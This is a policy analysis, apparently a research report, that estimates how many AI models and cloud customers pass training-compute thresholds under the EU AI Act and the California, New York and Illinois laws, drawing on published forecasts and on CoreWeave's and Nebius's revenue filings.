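The shortcut comes within a few models of both published medians, so it is a reasonable guide to how the forecast behaves. Kumar and Manning took the 10^25 threshold from the EU's AI Act and the 10^26 threshold from the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule since rescinded. Once the largest run has passed a threshold, the number of new models above it rises by about nine each year, so the running total grows faster each year.

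Most of the uncertainty comes from s, the largest run's share of the year's training compute, because a larger share leaves less compute for other models. Holding s at 50% in every year gives 38 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and holding it at 5% gives 179, a wider range than the published interval. Raising k from 0.9 to 1.1 only lowers the total from 96 to 78. Cutting the training share from 40% to 30% is equivalent to losing less than three months of industry growth, or about two models a year.

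The result also depends on the growth rate, and 4.1-fold a year fits the leading developers better than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or about 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity for AI chips overall at 2.6-fold. If training compute had grown at that rate since 2023, the shortcut would give 46 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 instead of 86.

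Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and its counts for those years are consistent with the models that developers released. This is weak support, because no known model passed 10^25 FLOP before GPT-4 in March 2023, so the observed count is zero for three of the four years at the EU's threshold and for all four at 10^26. The intervals are also so wide that few outcomes could have contradicted them. With s between 5% and 50%, the shortcut gives 5 to 46 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. A method that produced half as many models would probably have passed the same check.

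### A threshold that moves with the largest run

A relative threshold might cover every model that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date. The logarithm in the shortcut is then always 1, so the yearly count is 2.3 / s, or about 15 when s is 16%, regardless of total compute. Kumar and Manning's medians are therefore flat, at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

Those are new models, and the number under supervision at any time depends on whether older models stay covered after larger runs overtake them. If they do, a regulator would be supervising about 60 models by the end of 2028. If they don't, the total would stay small, but some models would lose oversight while millions of people still use them. A rule for cloud customers would avoid this choice, because a customer who stopped using much compute would fall below the threshold.

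So far, 36 known models above 10^25 FLOP have come from three to seven cloud customers. At the same ratio, 15 models a year would come from one to three customers, and the 81 models forecast to exceed a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 would come from 7 to 16. Both estimates are as rough as the one for Epoch's forecast.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, favour something close to a relative threshold. They recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a fixed level of capability gets harder to track as algorithms improve. Kumar and Manning's count falls in the middle of that range. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper with the same main title, give reasons for raising thresholds. As chips and algorithms improve, a fixed threshold covers more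 developers with modest resources, who find the requirements harder to bear, and the regulator's costs rise. Heim and Koessler would also raise the threshold if experience showed that the models just above it posed little risk.

But they share Egan and Heim's reason for lowering it, which is that better algorithms achieve more with less compute. For the same reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for powers to halt dangerous training, recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly. A model that could help someone build a weapon is still as dangerous after another company trains a larger one.

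Neither fixed nor relative thresholds cover a given level of capability for long. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At those rates, a developer could match it in December 2026 with between 4 × 10^22 and 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's fixed threshold. A relative threshold stops covering such a model sooner, because the threshold also rises with the largest run. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed for a GPT-4 equivalent grows by a factor of 9 to 27 each year.

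The choice therefore depends on whether the danger comes from what a model can do or from how far it is ahead of everyone else's. Heim and Koessler say thresholds should change with, among other things, society's ability to withstand attacks. If defenders can use last year's best models to find and fix software flaws, attackers gain less from having the same models, and it is reasonable to let the threshold rise. That argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because defences against them may take years to build.

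A relative threshold also depends on a single developer's largest run. Until February 2025, the largest run on Epoch's list was Gemini Ultra's, so a threshold at a tenth of it would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3, which xAI released that month at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have raised the threshold ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released later that month at an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would then have fallen below it despite being among the best models available. Something similar could happen whenever a developer uses a lot of compute for a modest result. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

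A relative threshold also requires knowing how large the largest run was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises existing thresholds for staying fixed while training compute doubles about every six months. It also finds that the regulators it compares rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. Under a relative threshold, an inflated figure from one developer would loosen the rule for all the others.

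A government would have to publish a threshold set relative to the largest run, because a cloud company could not work it out from its own records. A tenth of Grok 4's compute is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 35 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $95 million at the October transaction price. A single run five times as large as Grok 4's would raise the threshold to about $475 million. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tying a customer threshold to the compute produced each year, which seems more robust because no single developer controls that amount. Their threshold would also rise more slowly, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading training runs.

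Most proposals use a fixed number that officials review from time to time, but these reviews can be slow, as they have been in Europe. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation. France and Germany had pushed for a higher one to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio backed a revision and a way for developers to contest their classification. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Egan and Heim, and later BIS, had relied on this kind of review to keep the number of covered companies down.

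### The two forecasts and the observed counts

Kumar and Manning count to the end of each year and Epoch counts to the start, so the table puts both on the same dates. Epoch's figure for 2029 is based on the assumption that its count rises evenly between 2028 and 2030.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of | Shortcut version of Kumar and Manning | Kumar and Manning's median | Epoch's median scenario | Published estimates |
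|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8 | – | about 10 | 2 or 3 |
| 2027 | 25 | – | about 30 | 2 or 3 so far |
| 2028 | 51 | – | about 80 | |
| 2029 | 86 | 81 | about 157 | |

The forecasts nearly agree until the start of 2027. Two years later, Epoch's is almost twice Kumar and Manning's and above the top of their 90% interval. This is surprising because Epoch counts only notable models with a compute estimate, while Kumar and Manning count foundation models (large general-purpose models) in general.

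The difference lies in the middle of the size range. For 2028, Epoch's median scenario has about 9 new models within a factor of ten of the largest run and some 70 others above 10^26 FLOP, while the shortcut has 15 and 20. Epoch has more mid-sized models because it assumes steady growth in the number of notable models. Kumar and Manning have no separate assumption about how many models the industry makes, so in their method the number of mid-sized models can only grow if the largest run takes a smaller share or the slope is shallower.

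This is the most important disagreement for counting cloud customers, because mid-sized developers are the most likely to rent compute, and there will be several times as many of them if Epoch is right.

Against the published estimates, both forecasts for the end of 2026 look much too high. Even Epoch's conservative scenario had about 10 models.

July 2025 is a fairer test date, because Epoch was still estimating the compute of most leading models then. The two forecasts implied four or five models above 10^26 FLOP by that date, and Epoch's estimates showed Grok-3, Grok 4 and possibly Claude Opus 4. A gap of two or three models is too small to count against either forecast. Kumar and Manning's method also got the scale of the largest run about right. The shortcut gives 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025, and Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. But the method overestimated how many other models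 would exceed 10^26. A largest run of that size with s at 16% implies 10 models above 10^26 in the year, while three models would fit an s of about 50%, the top of the range.

The pattern is similar at 10^25 FLOP. The shortcut gives 29 models by mid-2025, close to the 33 that Epoch had found. By the end of 2026 it gives 72, twice the 36 models with published estimates. Adding the 22 models that Epoch could not rule out in 2025 and the roughly 20 newer ones without a compute figure would raise the count from 36 to about 78, so the forecast at this threshold could still be right.

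### Undisclosed training or different spending

Secrecy could explain nearly all of the gap at 10^26. If each of the 20-odd high-scoring models without a figure had passed that level, the total would be about 25. But several are successive versions of one product, such as GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, and may share an original training run, in which case Epoch would count that run once. So the true number is probably higher than three but lower than both forecasts.

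The missing runs would not have needed many chips. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many runs of that size a single site could complete in a month. Twenty GPT-4-scale runs total 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train four models at 10^26. Epoch's median estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 7.7 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Thirty runs of 10^26 would use 4% of that.

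However, developers also needed their chips for other work. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs. In early 2025, it would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve users and run experiments. He expected no such run until 2027, whereas the shortcut puts the first ones in 2026. If everything in the shortcut happened a year later, there would be 8 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026.

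OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was also true in 2025, less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute went to training released models, well below the 40% that Kumar and Manning assumed for the industry. Lowering that share from 40% to 10% would have about the same effect as delaying the forecast by a year, because compute in the forecast grows roughly fourfold a year.

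Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, has to be treated separately from inference because it is still training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says both have become more important relative to pretraining, and uses this shift to show how a good measure for a threshold can go out of date. Whether the shift lowers the count depends on the accounting rule. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% and, with one small exception, never more than about 14%. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to changing the deployed model's parameters. A model that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning would exceed a 10^26 threshold only if both counted.

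Epoch's definition includes later training, such as reinforcement learning, but developers rarely disclose how much of it they do. If they moved compute to reinforcement learning, the main effect would be that more large models went uncounted. If they moved it to inference or experiments, there would be fewer large models. The evidence for 2025 fits a real slowdown, because Epoch could still estimate most of the leading models and found few large ones. For 2026 there are too few estimates to tell whether developers are training fewer large models or disclosing less.

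Inference matters more to a cloud company than to a regulator of models. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference, even though running a model for longer is one way to get frontier performance from a smaller training run. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so any compute they move from training to inference is still rented. A developer that owns chips can also be a cloud customer. Google, for example, rents some of the capacity in xAI's data centres from SpaceX, which now runs them and also rents capacity there to Anthropic.

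## How many developers the EU and US state laws cover

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI laws with compute thresholds. These laws apply to developers whether or not they rent their chips, so we can't use them to directly count the cloud customers a rule would cover. But the experts who helped write the EU's rules estimated how many companies those rules would cover, and the rules have now applied for 16 months.

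### What the EU's thresholds cover

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Any developer that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also, among other duties, test the model, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. A model has systemic risk if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

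The European Commission's *Article 52*, as amended to July 2026, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins. The Commission could therefore receive notifications about models that don't exist yet, which no public database would include.

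A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is less capable than the leading models, but the duties apply until the European Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as covered.

For the lower tier, the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission says this is typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large training dataset. A model that size would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP by the formula for counting operations, more than eight times as many as Meta used for Llama 2-70B.

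The Commission and Epoch both treat everything a developer builds from the same large pretraining run as one model, even if the developer sells the versions under different names. Unlike Epoch, the Commission also counts the compute used to generate artificial training text, unless that text is publicly accessible. Epoch puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro just below the threshold, but the Commission's method would put it above if DeepSeek used more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP to generate training text that isn't publicly accessible.

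Companies that modify someone else's model become responsible for the result only if the change is large. The Commission's guide is a third of the compute that went into the original. A firm adjusting Llama 3.1-405B would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the $1,900 adjustment considered earlier would not count. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold:

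| Original model | Compute that makes the modifier responsible | Cost on H100s at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $6.3 million |
| Other general-purpose | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | $63,000 |

The Commission thinks that few modifications currently qualify but expects the number to grow as companies use more compute to modify models. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models and should not be unduly burdened for small changes. A small company could afford to exceed the threshold in the second row of the table.

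### Which deadlines apply

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Lawmakers have since postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but those delays don't affect the duties for general-purpose models.

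Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027, which exempts most of the known models for now. Of the 36 with published estimates above 10^25 FLOP, only GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max clearly came out after the cut-off. Newer models without a compute figure add to the number covered now, but some may be exempt because they share a pretraining run with an exempt model. A developer that has released nothing large since the cut-off has no systemic-risk duties yet, and this may be true of Inflection.

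### Five to fifteen expected

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety part assumed that "only about 5-15 providers" (the Act's word for developers) would have systemic-risk duties. They gave this number in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and derived it from the Act's definition, which covers only models that match or exceed the level of the most advanced ones.

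The experts did not expect the 10^25 threshold to keep the number that low. They warned that it could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and Kumar and Manning had already forecast 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. The experts wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Their figure of 5 to 15 therefore reflects both what they expected and what they wanted the Commission to do.

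Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP on three dates from August 2025 to August 2026. Their forecasts range from 25 to 2,007. Published estimates have reached 36, or about 78 if every doubtful model counts. Both figures are close to the bottom of the range, so a regulator that had hired for the middle of it would have far too many staff.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they thought the lower one would include older models that probably posed no systemic risk. According to published estimates, only two or three models would exceed the higher threshold, far fewer than the 10 to 20 they wanted regulators to examine. The higher threshold could be about right if developers have been training larger models in secret.

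### What the EU's actual numbers show

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secret protection. As of early December 2026, it appears to have published neither the list nor the number of notifications.

| What it counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies expected to have systemic-risk duties, July 2025 | 5 to 15 |
| Developers worldwide with a published estimate above 10^25 FLOP | 13 |
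| Signatories of the full code of practice | 21 |
| Signatories of the safety chapter, including xAI | 22 |
| Developers with a published estimate above 10^25 FLOP that signed the safety chapter | 5 |
| Companies that received the Commission's first information requests | more than 30 |
| Public summaries of training data that independent researchers found | 39 |

The September 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the code's signatories. The list is a poor guide to the number of large developers, because any company with a general-purpose model can sign. Most signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, have no model with a published estimate near 10^25 FLOP. The five that do are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, NVIDIA, Zhipu, Inflection and Aramco are not on the list. A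 company can comply without signing, so their absence doesn't mean they are breaking the law.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed the code, which allows a rough estimate of the total. If the five are the only signatories that the Commission considers relevant, "most" implies a total of no more than nine. Amazon and Microsoft have also signed, and if both have models above the threshold, the total could be as high as 13. Either figure fits the drafters' expectation. The estimate depends heavily on one word, but the Commission knows which providers have notified it, and it would be odd to write "most" if the total were 30.

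The information requests cover a broader group. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent the requests on 24 August 2026 and put extra questions to developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler doesn't say how many companies received the extra questions. The total of more than 30 is the closest thing to an official count at the 10^23 level. It is probably too low, since the Commission may not have written to every developer it knows about and can't write to those it hasn't found.

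*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, gives a count of models that doesn't come from the Commission. AIAL searched for the summaries of training data that developers must publish. It found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one, leaving out models with the 2027 deadline. Epoch lists 521 models that were or may have been trained above 10^23 FLOP. Leaving out the models with the 2027 deadline probably explains much of the difference. Some of Epoch's models may also never have reached the EU market, and one summary sometimes covers a whole family of models.

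AIAL also had trouble finding the summaries. It found some by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AIAL couldn't tell whether the two shared a base model and so needed only one. Among Chinese developers, AIAL found a summary only from MiniMax, although Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and several others had recently released models. A count based on filings will therefore miss the companies that don't file, which are the ones a regulator would most want to find.

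Erben and colleagues suggest using customer checks at cloud companies to find undeclared training runs, but they add that the AI Act doesn't clearly authorize the Commission to require those checks.

### The AI Office's staff

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI Safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office…*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures in a reply to the European Parliament before enforcement began. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

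Forty people would mean roughly three to eight for each of the 5 to 15 companies the drafters expected, or a little over one for each of the 30-odd companies that received information requests. These are upper limits, because some of the 40 may not deal with individual companies, and the Commission hasn't published how many do. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the AI Office and national authorities.

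The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought the unit needed 100 people and the full team implementing the Act needed 200. The unit would supervise only 5 to 15 companies, so it would have 7 to 20 staff per company. The experts complained that the AI Office was so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier. They blamed slow recruitment and low pay, and pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce but pays technical staff well above normal government rates.

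Recruitment seems to have remained slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff and plans to hire another 35 by the end of that year, for a total of about 160. The office also has well over 100 responsibilities, many of them unrelated to the largest models. So far it has relied mainly on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. Where those are not enough, it plans to use its formal powers, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

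### California, New York and Illinois add a revenue test

The state laws use a threshold ten times the EU's and also consider company size. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

In California, developers that meet the compute test but not the revenue test have fewer duties than large developers, which meet both. A large developer has to publish a detailed report on the risks of each new model. Developers that meet only the compute test publish a shorter summary, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. Any developer above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to another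 analysis for the Legislature. California therefore has two counts, one of all developers above 10^26 FLOP and one of only the large developers.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 combine the same two tests and take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York had opened registration for large developers, which will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require large developers to commission independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's register could give the first official count of developers that meet both tests.

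None of the three states appears to have published an estimate of how many developers its law would cover. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature did estimate the Department of Justice's costs, putting them in the "low millions of dollars annually". At an assumed $200,000 per employee, $2 million would pay for ten people. But the analysis covered the bill as it stood before the September 2025 amendments, and the final law has the Office of Emergency Services receive incident reports, so the estimate is only a rough guide to what California now spends.

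### How many developers pass each test

The revenue test alone would cover well over a thousand companies, since every firm in the Fortune 1000, a ranking of American companies by revenue, has annual revenue above $500 million. Almost none of them trains large models, so the compute test excludes nearly all of them. The number of companies that meet the compute test depends on what models developers have trained without disclosing them.

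The table counts developers in three ways. The first count uses only published estimates. The second assumes that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, whose leading recent models lack an estimate, have all passed 10^26 FLOP. The third is for a hypothetical later date by which all 13 known developers above 10^25 FLOP, plus DeepSeek and Moonshot, have passed 10^26. Sorting the developers by revenue is a rough judgement, but most are far from the $500 million threshold.

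| Who has passed 10^26 FLOP | Compute test | Both tests | Compute test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with published estimates | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Also the seven with undisclosed compute | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| All 15 developers | 15 | 10 or 11 | 4 or 5 |

In the first row, xAI passes both tests because its affiliate SpaceX's revenue counts too, and Anthropic may be the second developer to do so. Zhipu and Moonshot in the next row, and Mistral and Inflection in the last, probably fall below the revenue threshold. DeepSeek is harder to classify because its founder also runs a hedge fund, whose revenue might count as an affiliate's.

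The second row is the most plausible for late 2026, though eight is probably a little high. Some of the seven may have stayed below 10^26 FLOP, and a state may be unable to enforce its law against the Chinese companies even if the law covers them. A reasonable estimate is that three to six developers pass both tests. The revenue test now changes the count by two at most.

The revenue test will matter more as computing gets cheaper. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million on H100s, or 38% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million. Only a company with rich investors or a rich parent can exceed the compute threshold with revenue below $500 million. If the same run costs $50 million to $75 million in 2030, many more companies below that revenue level could afford it.

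### Whether low revenue is a good reason for an exemption

The main argument for the revenue test is that a company with little revenue has fewer lawyers and safety staff, and must spend a larger share of its budget on the same report. Erben and colleagues worry that a threshold covering too many models could keep smaller developers out of the market. The EU's code instead addresses this by allowing simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies. The revenue test also saves the regulator work, and a company with few sales may have few users who could be harmed.

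But Egan and Heim's argument about cost applies here too, since a developer that can pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP can also afford a safety report. Erben and colleagues say one advantage of compute thresholds is that the thresholds already focus on developers with the most resources. If so, a second test of resources adds little protection for small firms and mainly exempts well-funded start-ups.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what a model can do or how many people use it. AIAL cites reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is comparable with the larger American models. Anyone can download and run many of the leading Chinese models, so a developer may have millions of users who pay it nothing. A test based on the previous year's revenue also lags. OpenAI earned far less than $500 million in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, so it would have been below the revenue threshold when it released GPT-4,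 then the leading model.

California deals with part of this problem by still requiring smaller developers to report serious incidents. That seems better than a full exemption, because the state learns that these developers exist and hears about accidents, while the developers avoid most of the paperwork.

A revenue test would work badly in a rule for cloud customers. Of the 13 developers with a known model above 10^25 FLOP, seven trained mostly on their own hardware, and all seven meet the test when affiliates' revenue is counted. The other six rented their chips or may have done so. Three of them, Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, probably have too little revenue to meet the test, which would leave only three cloud customers to check. Two of those would be OpenAI and Anthropic, which their cloud providers already know well.

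## How concentrated cloud use is, from company filings and job records

Cloud companies know how much each customer buys but seldom publish it except for their largest customers. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that supplies 10% or more of its revenue. These disclosures cover everything a customer pays for, so they match a threshold on total use better than one on single training runs. The revenue figures can be converted roughly into FLOP using an hourly chip price.

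### CoreWeave's largest customers

CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, mostly rents out NVIDIA chips, so its revenue is a better guide to chip use than the revenue of Microsoft or Oracle, which sell many other things. The table combines CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, the 2024 shares that Fortune (2025) reported, CoreWeave's first-quarter filing (CoreWeave, 2026), and the later filings that Sean (2026) transcribed for an investment newsletter in *Customer Concentration, Explained*.

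| Period | Revenue | Largest customers' shares | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $229 million | Top three customers | 73% |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | Microsoft 62%, another 15% | 77% |
| 2025 | $5.1 billion | Microsoft 67% | 67% |
| January to March 2026 | $2.1 billion | A 45%, B 20% | 65% |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | A 36%, B 26%, C 10% | 72% |
| July to September 2026 | $3.7 billion | B 30%, A 24% | 54% |

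CoreWeave identifies customers by letter instead of name in its quarterly filings, and warns that a letter may refer to a different customer than in an earlier period. Sean therefore does not treat Customer A's fall from 67% in the third quarter of 2025 to 24% a year later as a decline in one buyer's share.

The letters A and B evidently refer to the same two customers throughout 2026. Multiplying Customer A's share by revenue in each of the three quarters shows that it paid about $935 million, $927 million and $879 million, which adds up to 33% of the nine-month total. The filing gives the same share for Customer A over the nine months, and Customer B's quarters also add up to its stated 26%. If CoreWeave had swapped the two letters in the third quarter, the totals would have been 36% and 24%.

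Customer A is probably Microsoft. The customer that accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 can only have been Microsoft, and it paid $915 million, about the same as Customer A paid in each quarter of 2026. Microsoft's share seems to have fallen because CoreWeave's other business grew. Microsoft's spending matters more than its share for a threshold in FLOP, and that spending has hardly changed.

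Customer A's third-quarter spending would buy 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the October transaction price of $2.74 per H100-hour, and Customer B's would buy 5.8 × 10^26. At Amazon's price of $5.97, the figures are 2.1 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^26. Each customer's spending for the quarter would still buy more than 10^26 FLOP at $12.29, the highest on-demand price in IntuitionLabs' comparison.

Customer C paid CoreWeave at least $257 million in the second quarter, which would buy between 6 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, then fell below 10% of CoreWeave's revenue. In March, a customer with the same label had accounted for 22% of CoreWeave's unpaid bills but less than 10% of its revenue. If it was the same company, it may have been a large customer whose use was just starting. A revenue cut-off can miss such a customer for a quarter or two.

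### How many more could be below the 10% line

The filings also limit how many smaller customers could be above a threshold. In the third quarter of 2026, customers A and B paid CoreWeave $1,977 million and everyone else paid $1,684 million. At $2.74 an hour, 10^26 FLOP costs $190 million, so at most about eight of the others could have bought that much. At $5.97 an hour, it costs $415 million. None of the others can have paid that, because any customer that paid more than $366 million, 10% of the total, would have appeared in the filing.

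Nebius, an AI cloud based in Amsterdam, is a second case. Sean puts its largest customer at 33% of revenue in the same quarter. Total revenue was $981 million (Telecompaper, *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3*, 2026), so that customer paid about $324 million.

| Provider and assumed price | Customers above 10^25 FLOP in the quarter | Customers above 10^26 FLOP in the quarter |
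|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, $2.74 | 2 to about 90 | 2 to about 10 |
| CoreWeave, $5.97 | 2 to about 42 | 2 |
| Nebius, $2.74 | 1 to about 35 | 1 to 4 |
| Nebius, $5.97 | 1 to about 16 | 0 |

The upper figures are unrealistic because they assume that every remaining dollar came from customers who spent just enough to reach the threshold. But at the assumed price, the actual number of customers cannot be higher. Under a due diligence rule with a quarterly threshold of 10^26 FLOP, CoreWeave would therefore have to check at most about ten customers.

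The method fails for the largest clouds. Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2025 listed no customer above 10% of revenue, but its revenue was $282 billion, so a customer could have paid $28 billion without being mentioned. That is 68 to 148 times the cost of 10^26 FLOP. Oracle also reported no customer above 10% that year, when 10% of its revenue was about $5.7 billion, or 14 to 30 times that cost. Both filings are therefore compatible with either many or few customers above the threshold.

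Contract backlogs, the work customers have ordered but the provider has not yet delivered, are more revealing for Microsoft. It reported in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. Oracle's backlog was $523 billion at the end of November 2025. CoreWeave's was $55.6 billion in September 2025, according to its results on Business Wire (2025). Fortune (2026) reported $104.2 billion for June 2026, and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) gives about $132.5 billion for September.

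A backlog measures the volume of contracted work and gives almost no information about the number of customers. In March 2026 CoreWeave expected to deliver 36% of its $98.8 billion in contracted work within 24 months, or about $18 billion a year. At $2.74 an hour, that would buy enough compute for 93 customers to use 10^26 FLOP a year each, or for a single customer to use nearly 10^28.

The number of contracts is not a reliable count of customers, because one customer may sign several. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), executives said that one large cloud company had just signed its sixth contract and that nine of the ten largest customers had signed more than one.

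CoreWeave gets 98% of its revenue from advance contracts, so its on-demand customers together spent only about $73 million in the third quarter. That was enough for at most three or four of them to reach 10^25 FLOP. This supports Egan and Heim's expectation that a provider would know its largest AI customers in advance, at least if it sells mainly by contract.

### Four named customers above 10^26 FLOP a year

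Counting only the customers whose names and bills are known gives a lower bound for the whole industry. The table uses the higher price of $5.97, which makes the test harder to pass.

| Customer | Evidence | FLOP a year at $5.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Paid CoreWeave about $3.4 billion in 2025 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Meta | Ordered up to $14.2 billion from CoreWeave, from September 2025 to December 2031 | 5 × 10^26 on average |
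| OpenAI | Ordered up to $6.5 billion from CoreWeave, from September 2025 to May 2031 | 3 × 10^26 on average |
| Anthropic | Spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026 | Above 10^26 if 4% of it went on rented chips |

The row for OpenAI covers a single order. In its results on Business Wire, CoreWeave reported that OpenAI's total commitments to it were up to $22.4 billion. OpenAI also rents from several other clouds.

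Microsoft's figure is the most certain because it is for money already paid. The orders from Meta and OpenAI are maximum amounts, and CoreWeave can bill only for capacity it has built. In November 2025, CoreWeave announced delays at data centres that another company was building. But if Meta pays anything near the full sum, its spending in at least one year must reach the annual average, which is more than five times the threshold. Anthropic's spending is Epoch's estimate, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a huge margin to change whether Anthropic exceeds the threshold.

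So at least four cloud customers exceed 10^26 FLOP a year, or will during the life of these contracts. The minimum is also four at 10^25 FLOP, because the customers that companies name are far above both levels. CoreWeave's Customers B and C don't raise the minimum, since they could be OpenAI and Meta. Similarly, Nebius's largest customer could be Microsoft, which signed a $17.4 billion contract with Nebius in September 2025.

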